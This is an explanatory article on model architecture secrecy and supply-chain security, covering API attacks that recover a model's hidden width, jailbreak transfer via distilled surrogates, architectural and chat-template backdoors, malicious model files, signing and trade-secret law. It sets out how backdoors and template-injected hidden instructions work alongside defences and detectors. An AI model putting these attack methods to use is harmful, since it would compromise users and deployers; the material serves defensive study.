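| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| ran | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| the | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

A customer who receives all the scores sees only the last three columns, but can work out from them that column C is exactly twice column A minus column B. The model produces all five scores from only two numbers, so any further prompt will also give a mixture of columns A and B. The customer can conclude that the width is two, because if it were three, a third prompt would usually give a column that no mixture of the first two could match.

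The same reasoning works at any size. Put the scores from n prompts side by side in a grid Q, with one column per prompt. If the vocabulary has v tokens and the width is d, then

Q = W × H

where W is the output table (v rows and d columns) and H contains the hidden vectors (d rows and n columns). The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are not mixtures of one another. It cannot be more than d, and with enough varied prompts it normally reaches d. An outsider can therefore keep adding prompts until the rank stops rising, and the final rank is the width.

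Computers round numbers, so real columns are never perfect mixtures. Researchers instead calculate how much each extra dimension contributes to the scores and look for a sudden drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they found it at 757, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

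Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities, a rescaled form of the scores, for the five likeliest tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features revealed enough to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five models that the company offered at the start of 2024:

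| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The copied layer is the output table, but other versions of the table could produce the same scores. In the five-word model, doubling every word's row and halving every hidden vector would leave the scores unchanged, so no customer could tell the two versions apart.

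In separate work, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would make the estimate too high.

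Most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they inferred a similar number for gpt-3.5-turbo. They said the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Both inferences are reasonable, but there is no published figure to check them against.

The output table is a small part of a model. In Llama 2 7B, it has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the output table's weights.

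### What attackers can still learn and what stays hidden

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

The restrictions made the width harder to learn but did not hide it completely. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method for APIs that return a log-probability only for the token the model produces. NightVision collects enough of these values, over many prompts, to apply the same rank argument. It also estimates the number of layers from response times, since a deeper model takes longer to process a long prompt.

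On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of width were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. With that error, a 7-billion-parameter model would be estimated at about 3.5 or 10.5 billion.

The method also typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Ellis and colleagues ran all the models themselves and caution that they have not tested the timing estimates in varied serving environments. A provider that returns no log-probabilities would block the width estimate, which the depth estimate depends on.

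Other information is harder to withhold because it is in the answers themselves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size by asking 1,400 obscure factual questions, such as the year a particular organisation was founded. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and larger models can store more. The method uses open models of known size for comparison. A provider could hardly block it without also refusing ordinary questions. The estimate presumably depends on training as well as size, since a model that saw fewer facts would look smaller than it is.

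Hardware can also reveal a model's design. A larger layer takes more time, memory and energy to compute, so someone who can measure these may be able to infer its size without seeing any outputs. Security researchers call such indirect sources of information side channels. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. Few attackers have such access, so the risk depends largely on where the developer runs the model and who shares the machine.

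All of these methods recover sizes, but not the training data, the training method or an unpublished change to the attention block. An attacker may not need those details. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks tend to transfer between models that represent text in similar ways internally. Training a surrogate model on the target's answers to harmless questions, a form of distillation, made the two models more alike and the attacks more successful. An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate without learning anything about the target's design.

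An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can also use many surrogate models. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. For an average of 64.48% of images, at least one altered version made with the remaining surrogates fooled the target. They treat this as an upper bound. A real attacker would not know in advance which version would work and might have to submit many versions, which would give the detector's operator a chance to notice.

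### Whether secrecy costs attackers more than defenders

A developer can keep a configuration file private with almost no effort. Preventing outsiders from working out what it contains can be harder, and much of the burden falls on customers. For example, customers used logit bias to block unwanted words and control a model's output, and lost those uses when providers removed it. Adding random noise to the model's output scores would also impede attempts to infer the architecture, but could make the model less useful.

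Carlini and colleagues suggest padding the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is, which would mislead an attacker without taking any features away from customers. In a demonstration, they made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

When providers close these leaks, outside testers also lose a way to detect unannounced changes to a model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can detect such changes because the set of score columns a model can produce is effectively unique to that model. If the scores change but stay within the same set, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set itself changes, the provider has probably retrained the whole model.

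The same test could expose a company that breaches an open model's licence by selling the model as its own, although slight fine-tuning might defeat the test. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm, because knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* proposes another way to identify the model behind an output, but it also needs log-probabilities, so it works with very few commercial models.

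Secrecy can also make security tests harder to interpret. A customer who tests a deepfake detector with one surrogate might see an attack success rate of 7% and decide that the detector is robust. Mamede and colleagues' results show that the surrogate may just have been a poor match. Knowing the detector's architecture would make it easier for the customer to choose a better surrogate.

Defenders of secrecy can still argue that delay has value, and the API changes support them. In 2024 an outsider could learn the exact width of a GPT-3.5 model for $200, whereas NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the earlier method and gives a less precise answer. The added expense will deter some attackers, and a provider is more likely to notice strange prompts that total hundreds of billions of tokens. But the delay ends for everyone once one attacker publishes the result. The company cannot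 then replace the width as it would a stolen key, because that would usually mean training a new model.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of keeping a much simpler secret, whether a model has a defence against altered images. They ran nine attacks on defended and undefended image classifiers. The attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. A company might therefore gain by hiding whether its model has a defence.

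The next table gives the error rates of the target models under one of the attacks, using images from the ImageNet dataset:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company announces that its model is defended, the attacker will choose a defended surrogate and the error rate will be 36.41%. If the company says nothing and chooses at random, using an undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker cannot reliably choose a matching surrogate, and the expected error rate falls to 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. The defence itself lowers it far more, since the attacker could raise an openly undefended model's error rate to 58.16%.

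Secrecy produced a gain of between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and no gain in the other seven. The gain is small partly because the attacker can guess that the model is defended, which is usually the sensible choice, and prepare for that. Attackers may also be able to guess a secret architecture, because many language models follow the same basic design and their widths tend to be round numbers.

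An unusual architecture would be harder to guess than a yes-or-no fact, so hiding it could protect the model more. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that companies that can switch between several defences might benefit more from secrecy, but they did not test this.

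## Tampering with architecture and metadata

Keeping a model's design secret does not help a customer whose copy someone has altered. It can make the alteration harder to notice, because a customer who has never seen the genuine design has nothing to compare the copy with. Anyone can inspect an open model, but volunteers also convert open models to other formats, compress them and upload the results, and each step is an opportunity to change something. Sherman's one specific warning about architecture was that an attacker could alter it to insert a backdoor. Researchers have been building and testing such backdoors since 2022.

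### Backdoors in a model's structure

Most backdoors are in the weights. An attacker might add photographs with a small sticker and a wrong label to the training data, so the model learns to give the wrong answer whenever the sticker appears. Further training on clean data can weaken this behaviour, and retraining from new weights on clean data removes it.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) described a backdoor built into a model's architecture, which survived retraining from scratch. The backdoor responded only to a checkerboard pattern and did not always work. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an architecture could respond reliably to any pattern an attacker chose. In that paper's example, a driver who wants to avoid detection alters the published architecture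 of a model that reads licence plates, so that a sticker next to the plate makes the model report a wrong number. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own images, but the sticker still works. The driver never needs access to the company's data or computers.

The backdoor survives because training changes only the weights. A network also contains fixed operations, such as adding two numbers or picking the largest of several, and these stay the same however long the training lasts. Langford and colleagues built their trigger detector entirely from fixed operations. Call its output d, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If f stands for the network's usual scores, the altered design can compute

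final scores = f × (1 − d)

Suppose a network's usual scores for three possible answers are 2, 5 and 1. The backdoor leaves these scores unchanged unless the trigger is present, in which case it multiplies them all by zero. Retraining could change the 5 to a 6, but no change to the weights affects the result while the trigger is present, so the network cannot learn to work around the backdoor. This version only erases the answer, but others replace it with one the attacker has chosen.

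Langford and colleagues classified these backdoors by how they detect the trigger (two ways), how the signal travels through the network (three ways) and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any failure, which gives 12 types. They trained a model with each type on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Every backdoor worked whenever the trigger was present, and none reduced accuracy on ordinary images. When the researchers controlled the randomness in training, the backdoored and clean models ended up with identical weights, so a customer who compared only the weight files would find no difference.

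Ten of the 12 backdoors needed no more than 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the model by between 3.5% and 8%, which a user could notice only by timing a clean version for comparison. The other made the model more than 100 times slower, which any user would notice.

### Whether people and tools can find them

To test whether people could spot the backdoors, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 participants from a university computer science department, most of them undergraduates or PhD candidates. In one part of the study, participants had a minute to read each of two designs and then chose the one they preferred. When one design had a backdoor, they chose that design 33% of the time, and they mostly cited simplicity, coding style and familiarity as their reasons.

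In the other part, participants knew that a design might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to look for it. They found the backdoor in 11 of 30 attempts on backdoored designs, or 37%. (The paper's text gives ten out of 55, but the 55 include 25 attempts on clean designs.) The detection rate ranged from four out of five for one design to one out of eight for another. Participants also suspected something in ten of the 25 attempts on clean designs, often because of harmless code such as a line that rescales images.

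The researchers describe these results as anecdotal. The results are good evidence that a quick look is unreliable, but a professional reviewer with a whole day might do much better. The researchers also tried two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard found many of the backdoors and GPT-3.5 found none, but both are obsolete, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could find.

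Reading the source code may not be enough to find a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes attacks in which a compromised conversion tool adds the backdoor after training, leaving no trace in the source code. Langford and colleagues therefore recommend checking the computation graph, the final list of operations that the computer will run. This is also difficult, because many legitimate models have unusual branches. They also suggest surrounding the model with extra trainable layers, which distort the input enough that a fixed detector may no longer recognise its trigger. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors and reduced performance slightly.

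It is unclear whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor in a real attack. Childress and colleagues report that the commercial scanner Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models. The warnings cover many kinds of problem, including structures that look like architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that any of these structures can be triggered.

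*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to language models. Online services often process several customers' queries together in a batch to use hardware more efficiently. The researchers showed that an altered design could copy data from one customer's place in the batch to another's, so an attacker could receive or replace another customer's answer. In a less predictable version, they pushed three models towards repeating the other customer's question, and succeeded 93% to 100% of the time when they altered the most suitable layers.

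They also built a checker that can prove a design is free of this problem. It numbers the customers and follows those numbers through every operation in the graph, recording for each value the lowest and highest numbers among the customers whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on customer 2 has the pair (2, 2). If an operation mixes it with data from customer 5, the result has the pair (2, 5), and no later operation can make the two numbers equal. The design is safe if every value in customer 2's answer has the pair (2, 2), and likewise for every other customer.

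Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269, and reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. The leaks were accidental and came from a compression step that rounds numbers according to the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one customer's input can slightly change another's result. The checker handles only one file format, requires the size of every grid of numbers in advance, and does not support every operation. Each proof applies only to the input size tested. The checker would not catch the licence plate backdoor, which moves no data between customers.

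### Harmful configuration files and chat templates

An attacker may be able to cause harm by editing a model's configuration file without changing the architecture. Llama 2's configuration file contains little besides dimensions, but others include file paths, web addresses or the names of other repositories. If an attacker changes one of these entries, software that relies on it may load a harmful file from somewhere else.

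Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for such entries in 150,000 Hugging Face repositories. Simple rules flagged 13,091 repositories for file paths, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories. They then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with ConfigScan, which uses a language model to analyse a configuration file together with the code that loads it. ConfigScan classified only two as risky, and a manual check confirmed that the others were harmless.

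Most unusual entries are therefore probably innocent. Such rules pick up cases like the copy of Llama 2 that contains a storage path from a research group's server. But the sample included only flagged repositories, so it doesn't show how many harmful files the rules missed.

A chat template gives an attacker more options because it is a small program. Chat models need conversations in a particular format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's answers. The template puts each conversation into that format before the model processes it. In GGUF, a popular file format for compressed models, the template is a metadata entry in the same file as the weights.

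*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered chat template can add hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. The researchers tested 18 models. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in a separate test the models inserted the attacker's web links more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss of performance. Defences that inspect users' messages or web pages cannot catch the hidden instructions, which come from the template. The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, where security scans raised no warning, and later removed them.

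Unlike weights, a template is readable text, so a reviewer can check it. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it with the one the original developer published. This works well for exact copies, but many organisations change their templates for good reasons, and the comparison would flag every change. A platform could instead scan for suspicious combinations of features, although a careful attacker could disguise them. *BadTemplate* (2026), another study of the same weakness, proposes using a language model to judge templates.

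A full review of the templates on Hugging Face seems manageable. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files there but only 3,130 distinct templates, so the platform could examine each template once and then check only new ones. When the researchers published their work, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, an application for running models, had committed to a fix.

Metadata can also carry ordinary malware, as the eight-nation guidance warns. In 2024 a researcher disclosed that a flaw in a library for running language models let a template run commands on the user's computer. The library's developers fixed the flaw, but the fix does not prevent the attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, which uses only normal template features to alter the model's answers rather than run commands on the computer.

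### Missing and false lineage

Gaps in metadata can do harm even without an attacker, for example by hiding a flaw that a model inherited from an ancestor. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) investigated how common such gaps are on Hugging Face. From a January 2025 snapshot, they selected 317,133 language models that had a task label and a configuration file.

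The study examined the labels on family links that uploaders had already declared. For 167,089 models (52.7%), the links had no label for the reuse method, meaning how someone turned the parent into the child. These methods include fine-tuning, compression, distillation and merging several models into one. In addition, 188,976 models (59.6%) had no declared licence.

The researchers' method, SemFin, predicts the missing labels from the names, but not the values, of the entries in a model's configuration file and from the tags on its web page. The names are useful because reusing a model tends to change which entries the file contains. Compressing a model adds entries about compression, and fine-tuning often adds an entry about the new task. On 16,579 models set aside for testing, SemFin predicted the reuse method correctly 83.2% of the time and the licence 74.2% of the time. Copying the most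 common label from related models was right at most 68% of the time for either, even counting only the models for which that approach could make a prediction.

They then listed the reuse methods along each chain, from its oldest ancestor to its newest descendant, counting consecutive repeats as one. A model that someone fine-tuned twice and then compressed would have the pattern "fine-tuning, compression". The declared labels produced 76 different patterns. Adding the predicted labels raised the number to 155, of which 86 did not appear in the declared metadata.

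Some of the 86 patterns are probably errors, because SemFin predicts about one reuse method in six wrongly and a single wrong label can create a pattern that nobody used. The error rate may be higher for the unlabelled models, because the test included only models with complete labels. The change in the most common pattern, chains that involve only fine-tuning, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a few odd cases. The share of these chains rose from 39% to 57%, which suggests that people often fine-tune a model without recording it.

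SemFin is also poorly suited to catching lies. Its training labels came from model names, tags and model cards, so it reproduces what uploaders usually declare. It also does not examine the weights, so it could not tell a fine-tuned model from its parent if someone kept the parent's configuration file and tags.

A missing or false licence record can create legal trouble. Suppose model A's licence forbids commercial use, and someone fine-tunes it and publishes the result, model B, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company that reads only B's page might build a product it has no right to sell. Ajibode and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the sequence of licences along each chain. In the declared metadata, 87 of 250 distinct sequences (34.8%) contained at least one conflict. With predicted licences added, 154 of 419 did (36.8%). The most common conflict was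 a move from a non-commercial licence to a commercial one.

These percentages count each distinct sequence once, whether it occurs in one chain or 10,000, so they do not mean that a third of the models have a licence problem. The study's list of the most common sequences shows that at least 88% of chains had the same licence label throughout, so these conflicts could affect at most about 12% of chains. About a tenth of all chains had only the label "other", which could hide more conflicts. The 87 sequences from declared licences are firmer evidence than the rest, because SemFin gets about one licence in four wrong. The researchers stress that their definition of a conflict is not legal advice.

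Hugging Face could still use predictions like these to suggest an entry when someone uploads a model, and ask that person to confirm it. Copying the predictions into an AIBOM without that confirmation would be a mistake, because it could fill a gap with a false entry.

### Safer file formats, hashes and registries

Many developers have saved models with pickle, a Python format whose files can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 753 posts from a collection of 312,868 developer security discussions and found that this was one of the most frequent problems. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four real malware samples in model files, including one designed to give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

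Safer formats such as safetensors store only the weights and a plain description of them, so opening the file runs no code. Hugging Face also scans uploads for unsafe pickle content, as *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes. These measures protect the computer that loads the file, but they do not remove a harmful chat template or an architectural backdoor, which consists of ordinary arithmetic.

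Hashes detect any change, but only in the files they cover, so developers can publish a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its hash. However, an attacker who can replace the files on a download page can often replace the manifest too.

A model registry is a catalogue of models, and companies often keep a private one for models they have approved. Staff check a download once and record its exact version and hashes, and everyone else in the company uses that copy, so later changes to the public copy do not affect them. Langford and colleagues mention attacks on Hugging Face in which people re-registered names that had belonged to other models, so that programs loading a model by name could receive the attacker's files. A private registry would prevent this, but it would also preserve any backdoor that was in the model when staff approved it.

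### What a signature on a model proves

Model signing makes it much harder to replace a manifest unnoticed. Producing a valid signature requires the developer's private key, which is kept secret. The developer publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

Suppose a company called Alder releases a chat model for pharmacies. It lists the hashes of the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and model card in a manifest, then signs the manifest. A pharmacy downloads the release from a public repository and gets Alder's public key directly from Alder. It checks the signature, calculates the hash of each file and compares the results with the manifest. If everything matches, the pharmacy knows that someone with Alder's private key approved exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since.

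The following table shows how the check would turn out in six situations:

| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger changed the chat template | Fails | The template's hash does not match the manifest |
| A stranger changed the template and signed a new manifest with a different key | Fails | The signature does not match Alder's public key |
| A thief stole Alder's private key and signed altered files | Passes | The signature is as valid as one from Alder |
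| A stranger offered an old release with a known flaw | Passes | Alder did sign those files |
| Alder unknowingly used a design with a backdoor | Passes | The backdoor was already there when Alder signed |
| The model card falsely says that pharmacists reviewed the training data | Passes | The hash covers the words on the card, not whether they are true |

Alder can close some of these gaps by protecting its key with encryption and access controls and by publishing a list of releases that customers should no longer use. A backdoor present from the start is much harder to deal with, even if the pharmacy has all the files and plenty of expertise. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes backdoors in the weights that no efficient algorithm can detect, assuming a certain mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe. The pharmacy would have to rely on Alder having built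 the model carefully.

Provenance records can give the pharmacy some evidence of how the model's files came to exist, such as which design, datasets and software Alder used, with a hash for each. Langford and colleagues argue that such records should cover architectures as well as data and weights. If someone later finds a backdoor in a published design, the pharmacy can check whether its model used that design. A signature on the record shows who made the statements in it, but not whether they are true. Records that the training system produces automatically are harder to falsify than a form someone fills in afterwards, and attestation by secure hardware can strengthen them.

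Legitimate changes to a model also need records. If a volunteer compresses Alder's model into a GGUF file, the new file has a different hash and Alder's signature no longer covers it. The volunteer would have to sign the new file and attach a record that identifies Alder's release as the source. The pharmacy could then trace the file back to Alder, but it would still need to trust the volunteer's work or repeat the conversion and compare the results. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files currently circulate without such signatures or records, so someone can replace a chat template at this stage without leaving evidence in the file.

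## Architecture and training methods as trade secrets and controlled technology

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a file, but it does not stop a competitor from using the file's contents. To prevent this, developers of closed models rely mainly on trade secret law, backed by contracts and ordinary security. Governments also use export controls, which restrict what a company may send to other countries. Neither trade secret law nor export controls gives a developer the exclusive right to a method, so the value of the protection depends largely on how quickly competitors could lawfully learn the method or replace it.

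### What makes information a trade secret

The United States and the EU apply similar tests. Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret, including designs, methods, formulas and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. The same definition applies to criminal prosecutions and to civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

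The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can be secret in its "precise configuration and assembly" even when the individual parts are public.

Patents and copyright work differently:

| | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright |
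|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information that is valuable because it is secret | An invention that is new and not obvious | Original expression, such as text or program code, but not the method behind it |
| Effect of publication | Ends the protection | The application itself becomes public | None |
| Duration | As long as the secret lasts | Usually 20 years from filing | Decades, often the author's life plus 70 years |
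| A competitor independently develops the same thing | May use it | May not use it without permission | May use it |

Suppose a developer invents a new kind of attention block. Copyright protects the developer's code, but a competitor could write new code that does the same calculation. A patent would cover the block itself, but the application would have to disclose how it works. The developer would also struggle to enforce the patent, because it could not inspect a competitor's closed model for the block. Keeping the design secret avoids these problems for as long as the secret lasts.

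### Architecture, data mixture and parameter count

An architecture can be a trade secret only if the developer keeps the files that describe it private. Anyone who downloads Llama 2 also gets config.json, so nothing in that file is secret. A company that offers a model only through an API can still claim an unpublished attention block or an unusual arrangement of layers as trade secrets, but not the standard transformer parts around them.

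A data mixture is a stronger candidate for trade secret protection. Meta trained Llama 2 on publicly available sources but did not disclose which ones it selected or in what proportions, and the EU's definition of a trade secret covers this kind of secret combination. A competitor who obtained the mixture could skip many of the experiments needed to find a good one. The results of failed experiments can also be valuable, because a competitor who knew them could avoid repeating those experiments.

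A parameter count is a much weaker candidate for trade secret protection. It may well be secret, and a competitor could use it to estimate what a model costs to run. But it does not reveal how to train a better model, and it may be easy to work out. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, excludes information that is "readily ascertainable through proper means". When Carlini and colleagues could find the width of a GPT-3.5 model for $200, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that the width was not readily ascertainable. Its later API changes made the width harder to find, which would strengthen its argument.

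Reasonable steps do not have to be perfect. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whose prosecution is described below, copied files for nearly a year, yet a jury still found that they contained trade secrets. A developer can also share a secret with a cloud host or an annotation vendor if a contract obliges the recipient to keep it confidential. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. That would help show reasonable steps for the weights, but it would not protect a data mixture that may also appear in staff presentations, spreadsheets and contracts with suppliers.

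### Why competitors may lawfully learn the secret

Trade secret law restricts how people obtain and use someone else's information, but it does not reserve that information for one owner. Under the U.S. Code, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Article 3 of the European Union directive also allows independent discovery, and it allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession.

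Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the pharmacy model, finds that its model makes fewer errors if it trains on medical text last, and keeps this private. Engineers at a competitor then run their own experiments and reach the same conclusion. The competitor is free to use the method without paying Alder, and if it publishes the method, Alder can no longer enforce the secret against anyone. A patent would have let Alder stop the competitor, but Alder would have had to publish the method to get one. The risk of independent discovery is considerable where several well-funded companies are working on the same problems.

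A provider's terms of use may forbid customers to reverse engineer its model, and a customer who does so anyway may be liable for breach of contract. Whether the customer has also misappropriated a trade secret is a separate question. The directive protects people who test a product in their possession only if they have no valid legal duty to refrain. US law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a customer who lied to get an account would be in a weaker position than one who merely ignored a clause in the terms.

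### How much training methods are worth

The main evidence that such secrets are valuable comes from estimates of algorithmic progress, the improvements that let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one numerical scale to compare models that were not tested on the same ones. It estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

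At that rate, a result that takes 600 units of computing power today would take 100 a year from now. A developer using six-month-old methods would need about 2.4 times (roughly the square root of six) as much computing power as a rival with current methods. If the rival's training run cost $100 million, the same result would cost the developer with older methods about $245 million.

The sixfold figure is an upper limit on what secrecy is worth, because it includes published improvements. It covers architecture, data and training methods together, so it does not show which most deserves protection. Researchers outside the companies also have to estimate how much computing power many closed models used.

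Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

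According to the same account, outsiders have often overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, outside estimates of algorithmic progress would be too low, because the recent models would have achieved their results with less computing power than outsiders assumed.

Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Kaplan did not conclude that it had stopped mattering. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Because experiments require computing power, a leaked method could be very useful to a competitor, who could skip many of the experiments that led to it.

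Kaplan's post also compares the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Lower loss and higher scores are better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Most of these differences must therefore come from what happened after pretraining. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at almost the same loss. A competitor who stole only the architecture and the pretraining recipe would not have whatever produced these gains. Part of the gain may come from using more computing power for reinforcement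 learning, or from letting the model reason for longer before it answers, so the table does not isolate the value of a better method.

Better pretraining does not translate directly into capability. 机器之心 cites an analysis by the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

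Developers' decisions about what to publish also suggest what they consider valuable. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November 2026, he acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said that disclosing information about computing power had a competitive downside but that the issue had become too important to keep secret, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

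Anthropic was less willing to reveal its methods. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data and access to staff, but removed details of what was driving the acceleration from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

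A company has reason to make its secrets sound valuable, especially in the month it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did. But both companies published results that show how good their models are and withheld the methods that made them good, as one would expect if the methods were worth more to a competitor than the results.

### How quickly others catch up

Much of the knowledge behind a model is already public. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" (Touvron et al.) gives the models' dimensions, learning rate and fine-tuning methods, and other open-weight developers have also published detailed papers. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which makes the architectures public too, so American developers can study them for ideas.

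Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The Ninth Circuit tells jurors that facts an employee learned at work can be trade secrets, even if the employee only memorised them, but that the personal skills and talents an employee develops are not. An engineer may therefore take a general sense of how to diagnose an unstable training run to a new employer, but not the exact settings that fixed one. It can be hard to distinguish general skills from secret facts. Most of the leading American developers are in California, where employers generally can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

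ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, compares following the leading AI companies to drafting in a cycling race, where a rider behind the leader uses less energy. Companies a few months behind can adopt techniques already shown to work. They can buy the datasets and training environments that the leading companies used, often for far less a few months later. They can also read blog posts, hear ideas at parties or steal secrets.

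Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average, according to Epoch AI's figures in the same article. The author would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer before release. On either figure, the secrecy of American methods has not kept Chinese companies far behind, although it may have widened the gap.

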